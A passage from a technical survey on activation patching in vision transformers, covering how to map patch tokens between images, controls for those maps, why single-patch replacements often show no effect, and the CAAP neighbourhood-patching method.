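The method is less conclusive on the paper's harder task. Each image contains two pairs of objects, and the model must say whether both pairs show the same relation, for example whether both consist of matching objects. The paper notes that in about half of these trials, copying the answer from the source image would produce the expected result without any transfer of colour or shape. This may explain why accuracy stayed near 50% in deeper layers.

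#### The dormant-pathway objection

Distributed alignment search chooses a subspace because replacing it changes the output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show that such a subspace may not represent the quantity in question. Replacing one direction $v$, a vector of length 1, works as follows:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \left(v^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top}h_{\text{target}}\right) v .$$

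Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. The first differs between the source and target runs, but no later part of the model uses it. Later parts do use the second, but it is zero on all normal inputs. The source activation is $(1, 0)$ and the target activation is $(-1, 0)$. Replacing the entire target activation with the source activation doesn't change the output.

Now let $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two coordinates. The projections of the source and target on $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the replacement adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ and gives $(0, 1)$. This activates the second coordinate and changes the output. The result would seem to show that $v$ carries the quantity that distinguishes the two inputs, although the model never uses the second coordinate on normal inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second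 dormant.

They found this in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on the task with John and Mary described earlier. Replacing a learned direction in the hidden values of one MLP layer flipped 4.2% of the model's predictions, a small share, but replacing all of those hidden values flipped none. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, replacing the rest flipped only 0.2%.

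Makelov and colleagues argue that subspace methods are safer in the residual stream than in the hidden values of an MLP. Those hidden values reach the rest of the model through a single output matrix, which discards most directions because the hidden layer is much wider than its output. The residual stream passes to every later layer, so fewer of its directions go unused. In the same experiment, a direction in the residual stream flipped 74.8% of predictions, and still flipped 63.1% without its disconnected part. They also suggest that the false effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

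Lepori and colleagues apply their method to the residual stream because of this objection. They also evaluate it on images they did not use to train the intervention. Their wrong-object control does not address the objection, because a direction that exploits a dormant pathway could also depend on the right object's colour.

In a more relevant experiment, they put new colour vectors into both objects at once and checked whether the model still compared them. Two identical vectors should make the answer "same", and two unlike ones "different". This worked best for vectors made by adding two stored colours, somewhat less well for averages of two colours, and not at all for random vectors. If the subspace merely pushed the answer towards "same", inserting unlike vectors would not turn it to "different". But the comparison works only for vectors close to those the model normally produces, so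 the result supports the claim that the model uses the subspace within a limited range.

#### Which object remains to be named

Roles can also come from the text prompt. Assouel and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B an image of two objects and a caption that named only one of them, so the model had to describe the other. For example, the image might show a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, with a caption that names the red square. In the source image, the two objects have swapped places.

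Assouel and colleagues replaced the outputs of single attention heads at the last token of the prompt. If a head carries the location of the object still to be named, the replacement points to the left, where the target image has the red square, and the answer should become "red". If the head carries that object's colour, the answer should not change, because the object is blue in both images. Heads in layers 18 to 21 carried the location. Using a second source image that kept the locations but changed the features of the object still to be named, they identified heads in layers 21 to 27 that carried those features. They used 50 samples per condition.

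This experiment replaces no image tokens, so it needs no map between the images' patches. The caption defines the role, and the last token of the prompt serves the same function in both runs.

They then used role matching to repair errors. The model names missing objects less accurately when the objects in the image share colours and shapes. In such images, they replaced the residual stream at the last token in layer 18 with an average from images with distinct objects, matched only by the location of the missing object. On a 4 × 4 grid of objects, accuracy rose from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% on images with distinct objects. On a 3 × 3 grid, it rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 99%.

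In these layouts, every object stands at a fixed point of a regular grid and the left object is always in the left location, so the results cannot separate an object's location from its order among the others. *The Dual Mechanisms* separated the two by shifting whole rows of squares. Role matching also needs a hypothesis about the objects' roles before the experiment begins. In an ordinary street photograph, it may be unclear what roles the cars and people have in the model's computation.

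### Matching by features

Feature matching needs neither an outline nor a hypothesis about roles, because the token vectors determine the pairs.

1. Run an image encoder on both images and take the patch tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ of the target and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of the source at one layer. Leave out the class and register tokens.
2. For every pair, compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij} = t_i^{\top}s_j / (\lVert t_i\rVert\,\lVert s_j\rVert)$.
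3. Choose pairs from the matrix $S$ with one of the rules below.
4. Discard pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold, so that an object missing from the source image doesn't receive an arbitrary partner.
5. Replace the activations of the paired tokens.

There are three common rules for choosing pairs. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each target token its most similar source token. Mutual matching keeps a pair only if each token is the other's best match. Optimal transport, in its simplest form, finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity.

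The rules can disagree even for an object of three tokens. Suppose each image shows a cup whose handle, rim and base each take up one token, with these invented similarities:

| Target \ source | handle | rim | base |
|---|---|---|---|
| handle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| rim | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| base | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching picks the best match in each row. It matches the target's handle and rim to the source's handle, and the target's base to the source's rim, leaving the source's base unmatched.

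Mutual matching also checks the columns. The source's handle is most similar to the target's handle, so that pair stays. The source's rim is also most similar to the target's handle, so the other two matches are dropped. This leaves one of the three tokens with a partner, which is the correct one.

One-to-one assignment chooses the pairing with the highest total out of the six possible. The correct pairing, on the diagonal, totals 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 = 2.00. Swapping handle and rim gives the highest total, 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, so the rule chooses a wrong map. A widely used variant of optimal transport spreads each target token over several source tokens. The experimenter must then copy a weighted average, which may be a vector that the model never produces on a real image.

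How well any of these rules works depends on the encoder. *Spec2R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) compared DINO, a self-supervised model, with DeiT-III, which learned from class labels. DINO's patch tokens followed object outlines more closely in later layers. In DeiT-III, the MLP parts of blocks 5 to 8 added differences between neighbouring patches that did not correspond to object boundaries. A nearest-neighbour search on such tokens is likely to jump between unrelated positions.

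Middle layers may be a better choice than the last one. Wróbel and colleagues measured how well attention from the class token overlapped with objects, using the best attention head. In DeiT-III, the overlap was 17.0% in the last block and 43.8% in block 8. Attention overlap is only indirect evidence about the similarity of patch tokens.

They also fine-tuned the MLP layers and the classifier of DeiT-III for a small fraction of one pass through the training images, which raised the last-block overlap to 40.2%. The fine-tuned model is a different network, so an experimenter could not study it in place of the original, but could use its tokens to build a map and then replace activations in the original.

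Matching patch tokens across images is an established way to test representations. Wróbel and colleagues use it, without any intervention, to score how consistent tokens are between images of similar objects and between video frames. The experiments of Wang and colleagues, Lepori and colleagues, and Assouel and colleagues, and those in *The Dual Mechanisms*, take their positions from the edit, the drawing program, the layout or the prompt, so they provide no evidence on whether a feature-matched map works for activation patching.

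There is a reason for caution beyond the quality of the matches. If the experimenter matches tokens by the activations that they are about to replace, the procedure is circular. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between a target token and its partner is

$$\lVert t_i - s_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,S_{ij},$$

so the most similar source token is also the one that changes the target token least. Nearest-neighbour matching thus chooses the smallest replacement available and tends to make the effect look small.

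Suppose an experimenter is testing whether a layer carries the colour of the cup, which is red in the source and blue in the target. If the layer does carry colour, a blue cup token may resemble a blue napkin in the source more than the red cup, especially if the layer represents colour strongly. The map then copies blue onto blue, the output stays the same, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the layer has no colour information.

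Matching with features from another model, or from a different layer, avoids using the same activations for matching and replacing. This only partly solves the problem, because another model's tokens may also encode colour. Matching on greyscale copies of both images removes colour from the comparison, but this approach only works when the experimenter can remove the property under test from the images.

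### Avoiding the map

The class token has the same position in the sequence and the same function in every image, so the source class token can replace the target class token without any matching. Replacing all tokens by index also avoids the choice of a map, but it copies the entire state of the source run at that layer. Neither method shows which part of the image supplied the information, and what the class token contains depends heavily on the layer.

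A third way to avoid pairing is to add a direction instead of copying activations. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell whether two objects were the same. The probe's weights give one direction for "same" and another for "different". The researchers added the "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair and checked whether the model then treated the pair as different. The method needs a patch set but no source image, so it needs no correspondence map.

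In the CLIP model, the change worked reliably at layer 5 but much less well in deeper layers, although the probe could still decode the relation there almost perfectly. The deeper object tokens apparently still contain the relation after the model has stopped using it at those positions. As a control, the experimenters added the "same" direction to pairs that were already the same, which had little effect.

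Keeping roles aligned is easier in language-model research because the experimenter usually writes the prompts from a template. In the experiment by Makelov and colleagues, one prompt introduces Mary before John and the other introduces John before Mary. John is the repeated name in both, but his first mention comes at a different position. The template defines spans by meaning, such as "the repeated name" and "the other name", so the experimenter can look up where each span falls in every prompt.

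An image equivalent would be "the cup" or "the leftmost square". The object appears in both images, but experimenters need a mask or a known layout to locate it, and it may cover four tokens in one image and nine in the other. In text, they can choose names with equal numbers of tokens, but the size of an object in a photograph is harder to control.

### Controls for a correspondence map

A large restored effect doesn't show that the map is right. In the moved-cup example, the source image has a red cup in columns 1 and 2, and the target has a blue cup in columns 3 and 4. The experimenter measures the difference between the logits for "red" and "blue". The restored effects in the table are invented.

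| Map | What the target run receives | Restored effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object map | Red cup tokens at columns 3–4, in order | 0.70 |
| Identity map | Source tokens from columns 3–4, which show table | 0.30 |
| Shuffled map | Red cup tokens at columns 3–4, in random order | 0.65 |
| Same object, wrong place | Red cup tokens at columns 5–6, beside the blue cup | 0.10 |

The identity map removes the blue cup without adding a red one, yet it still moves the output almost a third of the way. Some of the object map's effect may therefore come from losing "blue" rather than gaining "red". Subtracting 0.30 from 0.70 gives only a rough estimate of the red cup's contribution, because the effects of removing one cup and adding another need not add up.

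The shuffled map keeps the same tokens and positions and changes only which token goes to which position. Here, the effect hardly drops, which suggests that each cup token carries the colour and that the pairing within the cup matters little. If the question had been about the cup's shape, a large drop would have been a reason to trust the aligned map. An object of 2 × 2 tokens has only 24 possible orders, 9 of which leave no token at its own offset, so the experimenter can run all 9 instead of sampling.

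Copying the red cup tokens to the wrong place tests whether the replacement needs to reach the target object. If the effect were as large as with the object map, it would mean that red cup tokens push the answer towards "red" wherever they are placed in the image, and the experiment would not show how the model links a colour to an object. The wrong-object control of Lepori and colleagues instead keeps the target position and takes the activation from a different source object.

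These controls should replace the same number of tokens as the main experiment, since replacing more tokens can by itself change the output more. Using the same image as source and target tests only the code, because the identity map must then leave the output exactly unchanged. This test misses an index that is off by the number of register tokens, because the error shifts source and target by the same amount. Copying a single token from a known square and comparing the altered position with the intended grid index will catch that mistake.

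## Why replacing one patch can show no effect

Even with the right correspondence map, replacing a single patch token often leaves the output unchanged. An object such as a cup usually covers several patches, and the model may need only some of them or may need several at once, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model ignores that part of the image.

### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose an object covers $n$ patches, and the clean and corrupted images differ only in those patches. At some layer, the experimenter controls how many of the object's tokens are clean. The table lists ways a correct output may depend on these tokens and, for each, the restored effect of replacing one token. In the threshold row, $t$ is strictly between 1 and $n$.

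| Dependence | When the output is correct | Restoring one token | Corrupting one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Any one token is clean | 1 | 0 |
| Joint dependence | All $n$ tokens are clean | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold dependence | At least $t$ of $n$ tokens are clean | 0 | 0 |
| Additive dependence | Each clean token adds an equal share | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe redundancy as an OR gate and joint dependence as an AND gate. Restoring single positions finds all the inputs of an OR gate, and corrupting single positions finds all the inputs of an AND gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this to label important connections. They search by both restoring and corrupting, and label a connection OR if only restoring finds it, AND if only corrupting finds it, and additive if both do. Under threshold dependence,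 testing one token at a time finds nothing with either method, so this rule cannot label the connections.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces part of the problem to the definition of cause behind such experiments, which counts an event as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. When two events are each sufficient for the effect, removing only one does not prevent it, so neither counts as a cause.

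### Nine patches, of which any three suffice

Suppose a cup covers a 3 × 3 block of patches, and the model recognises it whenever at least three of the nine tokens are clean. Restoring one token in the corrupted run leaves only one clean, so the restored effect is 0. Corrupting one token in the clean run leaves eight clean, so that effect is also 0. A sweep that replaces one token at a time would therefore show no effect at any position in either direction, although restoring any three of the nine tokens together switches the output fully. Corrupting tokens in the clean run changes the output only when at least seven are replaced, because six replacements still leave three clean.

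Real outputs are usually less abrupt. In a graded version, the output rises with the number $k$ of clean cup tokens and levels off at three:

$$f(k) = \min(k/3,\ 1) .$$

Restoring $m$ tokens then has the effect $f(m)$, and corrupting $m$ tokens has the effect $1 - f(9-m)$.

| Tokens replaced | Strict rule, restoring | Strict rule, corrupting | Graded rule, restoring | Graded rule, corrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
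| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the graded rule, restoring a token and corrupting it give different effects for every token. The single-token effects also don't add up to the effect of the whole cup, which is 1. The nine restoration effects sum to 3, and the nine corruption effects sum to 0.

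A single ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, can produce such a curve. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$ as an OR gate for two inputs that are 0 or 1. The graded rule is the same function with smaller weights, $f(k) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - k/3)$.

The two directions also have an exact relationship. Suppose the experimenter replaces whole token vectors at one layer and copies between equal grid indices. Corrupting a set $A$ in the clean run then produces the same state as restoring every token outside $A$ in the corrupted run. The outputs are therefore identical, and

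$$E_{\text{corrupting}}(A) = 1 - E_{\text{restoring}}(\text{all tokens outside } A) .$$

Corrupting one cup token thus tests whether the other eight, together with the rest of the image, are enough.

### The interaction of two patch sets

The interaction of two patch sets $A$ and $B$ that share no tokens is

$$I(A,B) = E(A \text{ and } B \text{ together}) - E(A) - E(B),$$

with all three effects measured in the same direction. If it is zero, the effects simply add. The meaning of the sign depends on the direction. For two redundant tokens, restoring gives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ and corrupting gives $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$. For two jointly necessary tokens the signs are reversed. A negative interaction in the restoring direction therefore indicates overlapping evidence, while a positive one indicates that the sets need each other.

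Testing pairs of single tokens would not reveal the structure of the nine-patch example. Under the strict rule, any two tokens have an interaction of 0 because replacing them has no effect, separately or together. But two disjoint pairs have an interaction of 1, since four clean tokens exceed the threshold and two don't. Under the graded rule, two single tokens also have an interaction of 0 (2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3), while two disjoint pairs have an interaction of −1/3 (1 − 2/3 − 2/3), a sign of redundancy.

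If $B$ is every token outside $A$, restoring both sets gives an effect of 1, and the relation between the two directions turns the interaction into

$$I(A, \text{rest}) = E_{\text{corrupting}}(A) - E_{\text{restoring}}(A) .$$

The difference between the directions therefore measures how much a set's effect depends on the rest of the layer. In the deer example it was 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, which indicates that tokens outside the animal's body carried some of the same evidence.

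In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the same gap, without the normalisation, for components of language models. They show that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's activation differs between the two inputs, how far the activations on routes around it differ, and how sharply the rest of the model curves between the runs. Similar inputs make the first two small. When prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked attention heads in almost the same order (correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.15 for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts were less similar.

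This is a reason to choose image pairs that differ only slightly. Choosing such pairs doesn't remove the problem if the model has a sharp threshold between the two images, because the curvature there is large. A gap of zero doesn't prove independence, since the strict nine-patch rule gives a gap of zero for every token.

### What a full search would cost

For a layer with $n$ patch tokens, replacing each one separately takes $n$ runs per image pair, and replacing every pair of tokens takes $n(n-1)/2$. Testing all subsets takes $2^n$.

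| Tokens searched | Single tokens | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cup tokens | 9 | 36 | 512 |
| 196 patch tokens | 196 | 19,110 | about $10^{59}$ |

An outline of the object therefore makes the full search possible, provided that the evidence really lies inside it.

A greedy search takes less computation. The experimenter corrupts one token, leaves it corrupted if the output hardly changes, and moves on to the next. In the strict nine-patch example, this ends with three clean cup tokens, and corrupting any of them would change the output more than slightly. The order of the search determines which of the 84 possible triples remains. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that greedy searches in the corrupting direction find only part of an OR gate.

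Random sampling avoids the dependence on order. The experimenter draws many random patch sets $S$, restores each one, and scores token $i$ by

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean of } E(S) \text{ with } i \text{ in } S \;-\; \text{mean of } E(S) \text{ without } i .$$

Under the strict rule, a cup token changes the output only when the set contains exactly two of the other eight cup tokens. If each token enters a set with probability 1/4, this happens in $28 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75^6 \approx 31\%$ of cases. The score is then 0.31 for each cup token and 0 for the background. Restoring one token at a time gave 0 for every token. With 3,000 sets, the standard error of a score is about 0.02. If each token instead enters a set with probability 2%, the cup tokens' score falls to 0.01, and at 90% it is practically zero.

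*Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked attention heads in video transformers by removing random groups of them, because removing one head often changed performance too little to measure reliably. Each of 3,000 trials removed a random quarter of a model's 384 heads, and a head's score was the average loss over the trials that removed it. The same procedure would work for patch tokens. It finds tokens that matter in combination, but to learn whether two tokens work together, the experimenter still has to compare removed sets that contain both with sets that contain only one.

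### Evidence that patches are redundant

Early evidence came from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), which set the pixels of randomly chosen patches to zero. With half the image blank, the vision transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of images correctly, while ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, classified 0.1% correctly. With 80% blank, DeiT models still reached up to about 60% accuracy. A nine-patch cup that needs three visible patches would be recognisable about 91% of the time with half the image blank, but only 26% of the time with 80% blank. The objects in these photographs evidently provide more redundant evidence than the cup, partly because many cover more than nine patches.

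Redundancy is only one explanation for this robustness, because some of the missing patches may never have mattered. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked patches by a score linked to the class token. Masking up to 70% of patches from the top of the ranking, which were mostly background, did not lower accuracy, but masking 70% from the bottom lowered it by up to 60%. Replacing one background token may have no effect because the token is irrelevant, while replacing one object token may have none because its neighbours carry the same evidence, so only joint replacements can distinguish the two cases.

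Naseer and colleagues also removed foreground patches, which they located with a self-supervised model, and the transformers were again more robust than the convolutional network. This result is better evidence for redundancy within objects.

Recent work exploits the surplus to make models faster. *RAPID* (2026) describes three influential methods: DynamicViT trains a small module to discard unimportant tokens, EViT uses attention from the class token to find uninformative tokens and fuses them, and ToMe merges tokens with similar vectors without retraining the model. *AdaMerge* (Lee, Go and Choi, 2026) gives more weight to important tokens when merging. On a model with 196 patch tokens, it cut computation by 23% and lowered accuracy by 1.06 percentage points. ToMe, merging away eight tokens per layer (96 in total), cut computation by the same amount but lowered accuracy by 2.73 points.

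*Prune-and-Merge* (2026) both discards and merges tokens, and reports a threefold speedup on a 100-class image dataset without retraining. *MaMe & MaRe* (2026) cites an earlier finding that vision-language models can discard more than half of their image tokens without losing performance.

It is less clear which layers have the most redundancy. Lee and colleagues argue that neighbouring patches are most redundant in early layers and that tokens diverge in deeper ones. Yet when they allowed only a little merging, their method merged the most tokens in the last block. The first two blocks had the most merging only when they allowed more of it. They also measure redundancy by how similar the token vectors are, but two dissimilar tokens may still be equally good evidence for the same class.

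These experiments remove or average evidence, whereas corrupting a token adds evidence from another image. For example, a token from a cat image may count as evidence against "dog" in a dog image. A model that tolerates missing patches therefore won't necessarily tolerate contradictory ones equally well.

In a different task, replacing a single token can be enough. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects, using a clean image with two objects and a corrupted image with one. Copying a middle-layer activation of one object's token from the clean run into the matching token of the corrupted run changed the prediction from 1 to 2. That object was present in both images, so its token in the clean run must have contained information about the total. The token was sufficient to change the prediction, but other tokens may have held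 the same total.

### Compensation by later components

Replacing a single patch can have little effect because several tokens carry the evidence, or because a later part of the model compensates for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed attention layers from language models and found that a later attention layer increased its contribution. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a recovery of about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a component usually still makes a visible difference. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) likewise found imperfect compensation for many heads in later layers.

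Compensation makes a group's importance hard to predict from the importance of each member. In the task with John and Mary, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed eleven heads of GPT-2 Small, including the backup heads. Removing them one at a time lowered the model's margin for the right name by a total of 0.67, while removing them together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the total from single removals and the drop from joint removal were about equal.

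Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that later components react to damage at all. They argue that some components always work against an earlier one, so removing the earlier signal also removes their opposition, which looks as if they were compensating. To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. In four language models, the contributions of 68 of 81 later directions changed linearly with the signal's strength. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths reasonably well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would produce a bend. An experimenter could run the same test on a patch token by mixing its source and target activations in different proportions.

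For vision transformers, the evidence is indirect. Naseer and colleagues observed that deeper layers attended mainly to the visible parts of damaged images, but this would happen whenever blank patches contain little to attend to. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) swapped one direction that carries depth information in a vision transformer. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2. The paper concludes that later blocks partly recompute depth from the rest of the vector. The experiment tracked the depth signal, so it doesn't establish that the blocks also repaired a final answer.

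Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the outputs of whole blocks with their average values. Their main models combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process tokens in sequence. In the smallest model, removing all six attention blocks reduced accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. As a control, they added perturbations of the same size with the channels shuffled, keeping the perturbations aligned across blocks. These reduced accuracy by only 7.8 points. The blocks therefore shared something that single removals did not reveal. However, several blocks doing the same work in parallel would also give this result, without any of them changing its behaviour. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, Kousar and Zia removed only one layer at a time, so those tests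 cannot show whether its layers compensate for each other.

In vision-language models, the language model comes after the encoder and can provide its own ordering signal when the encoder's is missing. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* examined answers that flipped when the experimenters removed a group of attention heads. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of these answers stayed the same no matter which single head they removed, compared with 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B. But removing a single head did move the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. An experimenter who records only whether the answer changes would report no effect for many heads that contribute, and the same would be true of patch tokens.

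### What a low correlation with the object can mean

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested in *Where To Look?* whether the tokens with the largest single effects lie on the object in question. They started with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt".

1. Record the similarity score for the original image and for a copy with added noise.
2. Restore one token at one layer in the noisy run, and compute the restored effect on the score.
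3. Measure the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the described object, as the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
4. Correlate effect and overlap across tokens, layers and images.

Across 100 samples the correlation was 0.062, and it stayed low in every layer. In six larger vision-language models, tested with two other kinds of image damage, the average correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09. Yet some tokens had large effects on their own. In Qwen-2.5, the highest-ranked token recovered an average of 80% of the gap when the image was blurred. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can be causally important even if it lies outside the region the question is about, and that the models may rely on information spread across the image.

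That may be correct, and in their examples several high-ranking tokens had no overlap with the box. But the same correlation could arise if all the relevant evidence were inside the box. The model uses the same nine cup tokens under both the graded nine-patch rule and the strict rule. Under the graded rule, each cup token has an effect of 1/3 and every other token 0, so effect and position on the cup correlate perfectly. Under the strict rule, every token has an effect of 0 and any measured differences are noise, so the correlation would be near zero.

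The overlap measure also lowers the correlation. A patch entirely inside the box scores the patch's area divided by the box's area, so it scores low if the object is large. Kumar S and colleagues present one highlighted token in CLIP, with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, as a mismatch, but a patch fully inside a box of about 20 patches would have the same overlap. Measuring the share of the patch that lies inside the box would avoid this dependence on object size.

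Noise over the whole image damages the background as well as the lady and her shirt, so restoring a background token may recover part of the match between image and text without providing anything specific to her. A source and target pair that differed only in the colour of the shirt would test the described property more directly. The ratio may also be unstable. In the only run of SmolVLM with blur, even the top token had a ratio of −0.49.

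An experimenter could separate these explanations by restoring all the tokens in the box together, then separately restoring an equally large set outside it. If the tokens in the box recovered most of the gap together but little individually, the low correlation would reflect threshold dependence. If the outside set recovered as much as the box, the model would be getting much of its evidence from outside the object. CAAP, which replaces a padded neighbourhood of tokens, does part of this test.

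## Replacing a neighbourhood or an object mask

Replacing a single token often has no visible effect, so experimenters replace several at once. They usually choose either a small neighbourhood or all the tokens that an object covers. They move the neighbourhood across the image so that every patch still gets its own score.

### A score for every patch

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes CAAP, a seven-step method that uses neighbourhoods to map which parts of a photograph support a classifier's answer.

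1. Run the classifier on the photograph, which is the source image, and store the activations of every layer.
2. Run it on a blank white image of the same size, which is the target image, and store those activations too.
3. Pick a patch. The patch set is its own token and the tokens around it, a box of 3 × 3.
4. From the first layer to two thirds of the way through the model, give these nine positions their activations from the photograph. All other patch tokens keep their values from the blank run.
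5. Let the class token compute through all the layers. It reads nine tokens from the photograph and blank tokens everywhere else. After the last replaced layer, the nine tokens resume computing as well.
6. Record the output for the class in question as the score of the patch in the middle.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every patch.

The correspondence map pairs patches that have the same grid index. This causes no problem here because the blank image contains no object that the copied tokens could miss or overlap.

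CAAP doesn't convert its scores into restored effects, but doing so would not change the map much. For a given photograph, the two unmodified runs have fixed outputs, so the conversion would subtract the same number from every score and divide every result by the same number, keeping the patches in the same order.

The copied tokens come from a run in which they could attend to the whole photograph, so a patch's score also reflects content its tokens took in from elsewhere in the image. Izadi and colleagues see this as an advantage over pasting pixels into a blank image, where a patch loses its context. They stop replacing tokens two thirds of the way through the layers because tokens in later layers take in more of the background.

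Running the model separately for every patch would be slow. Only the class token needs recomputing, so Izadi and colleagues add one class token per patch to a single run. Each class token can attend to its own patch set and the blank tokens, but not to the other class tokens. A photograph then takes two runs, regardless of the number of patches.

### One, five, nine or 25 tokens

Izadi and colleagues compared four patch sets on four large vision transformers: ViT-L/16, CLIP-L/14, DINOv2-L/14 and DeiT3-L/16. The sets were the single token, a cross made of the token and its four direct neighbours, a 3 × 3 box and a 5 × 5 box. Overall, the three larger sets gave maps that matched the objects better than the single token's maps did and better predicted how the model would react to losing pixels. The paper presents these results only as charts.

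The nine-patch cup from the previous section illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of a larger set. The model recognises the cup if any three of its tokens are clean. Suppose the cup is well away from the image's edges and everything else in the image is irrelevant. A patch then scores 1 if its set includes at least three cup tokens and 0 otherwise.

| Patch set | Tokens | Cup patches that score 1 | Background patches that score 1 |
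|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 box | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 × 5 box | 25 | 9 | 28 |

The single token misses the cup, and the cross locates it exactly. The 3 × 3 box also marks one background patch beside the middle of each side, and the 5 × 5 box marks three times as many background patches as cup patches. However, if the model needed six clean cup tokens instead of three, no cross could supply them, while the 3 × 3 box would still mark five patches inside the cup. The best size depends on how large the object is and how much of it the model needs, so reporting several sizes makes sense.

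Patches at the image border have smaller sets, because a 3 × 3 box contains only six tokens at an edge and four in a corner. On a 14 × 14 grid this affects 52 of the 196 patches. If smaller sets lead to lower scores, the map will be biased towards the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the object. The description of CAAP includes no correction for this.

### CAAP's scores

Two of the paper's measures test whether a map fits the model's behaviour. The deletion score tracks the model's output for the class as the experimenter blanks out pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, so a low score is good. The insertion score tracks the same output as they reveal the pixels of a blurred photograph in the same order, so a high score is good. The pointing game measures how well the map fits the object, as the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.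 The table compares CAAP with the best of nine other methods on each model.

| Model | Insertion minus deletion: CAAP | Best other method | Pointing game: CAAP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 (ViT-CX) | 73.4 | 53.1 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 (Libra IxG+) | 74.2 | 56.3 (Grad-CAM) |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 (ViT-CX) | 41.4 | 45.3 (ViT-CX) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 (Libra IxG+) | 82.8 | 70.3 (Grad-CAM) |

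ViT-CX masks patches, while Grad-CAM and Libra IxG+ use gradients. CAAP leads in six of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin.

CAAP's pointing-game result on DINOv2-L is much weaker than its results on the other models. It trails ViT-CX there, but the gap is within the margin of error, which is about 4.4 points for each method. The published percentages and margins fit a sample of 128 images, in which case CAAP would have 53 hits and ViT-CX 58. On the base-size DINOv2 model, CAAP led ViT-CX 57.0 to 51.6.

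Izadi and colleagues also compared CAAP with pasting the pixels of each 3 × 3 box into the blank image and recording the class score, without replacing any activations. In the pointing game, CAAP beat this method by 12 to 20 points on three of the four models, but on DINOv2-L it scored 41.4 and pasting pixels scored 52.3. The activations of DINOv2-L apparently carry less information about the object's location than the pixels do, possibly because some background tokens hold information about the whole image.

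The paper reports a large lead for CAAP over pixel pasting on insertion minus deletion, but its figures for pixel pasting are inconsistent. The printed differences are 10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2 for the four models, in table order. Subtracting the printed deletion scores from the printed insertion scores gives 13.9, 31.5, 29.6 and 31.2. With the recalculated values, CAAP still leads on every model, but by only 2 points on DeiT3-L and 7 on DINOv2-L.

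### Is the gain only smoothing?

The 3 × 3 boxes of two adjacent patches share six of their nine tokens, so adjacent patches get similar scores and the map becomes smoother. Some of the gain over single tokens may come from this smoothing and not from replacing tokens jointly. Write $a(j)$ for the score of a single token $j$, measured from the output of the blank run. If the effects of the tokens simply add up, the score of the box around patch $i$ is

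$$A_{\text{box}}(i) = \sum_{j \in \text{box}(i)} a(j) ,$$

which is nine times the average of the single-token map over the same box. In that case the experimenter could have blurred the single-token map and obtained the same ranking of patches.

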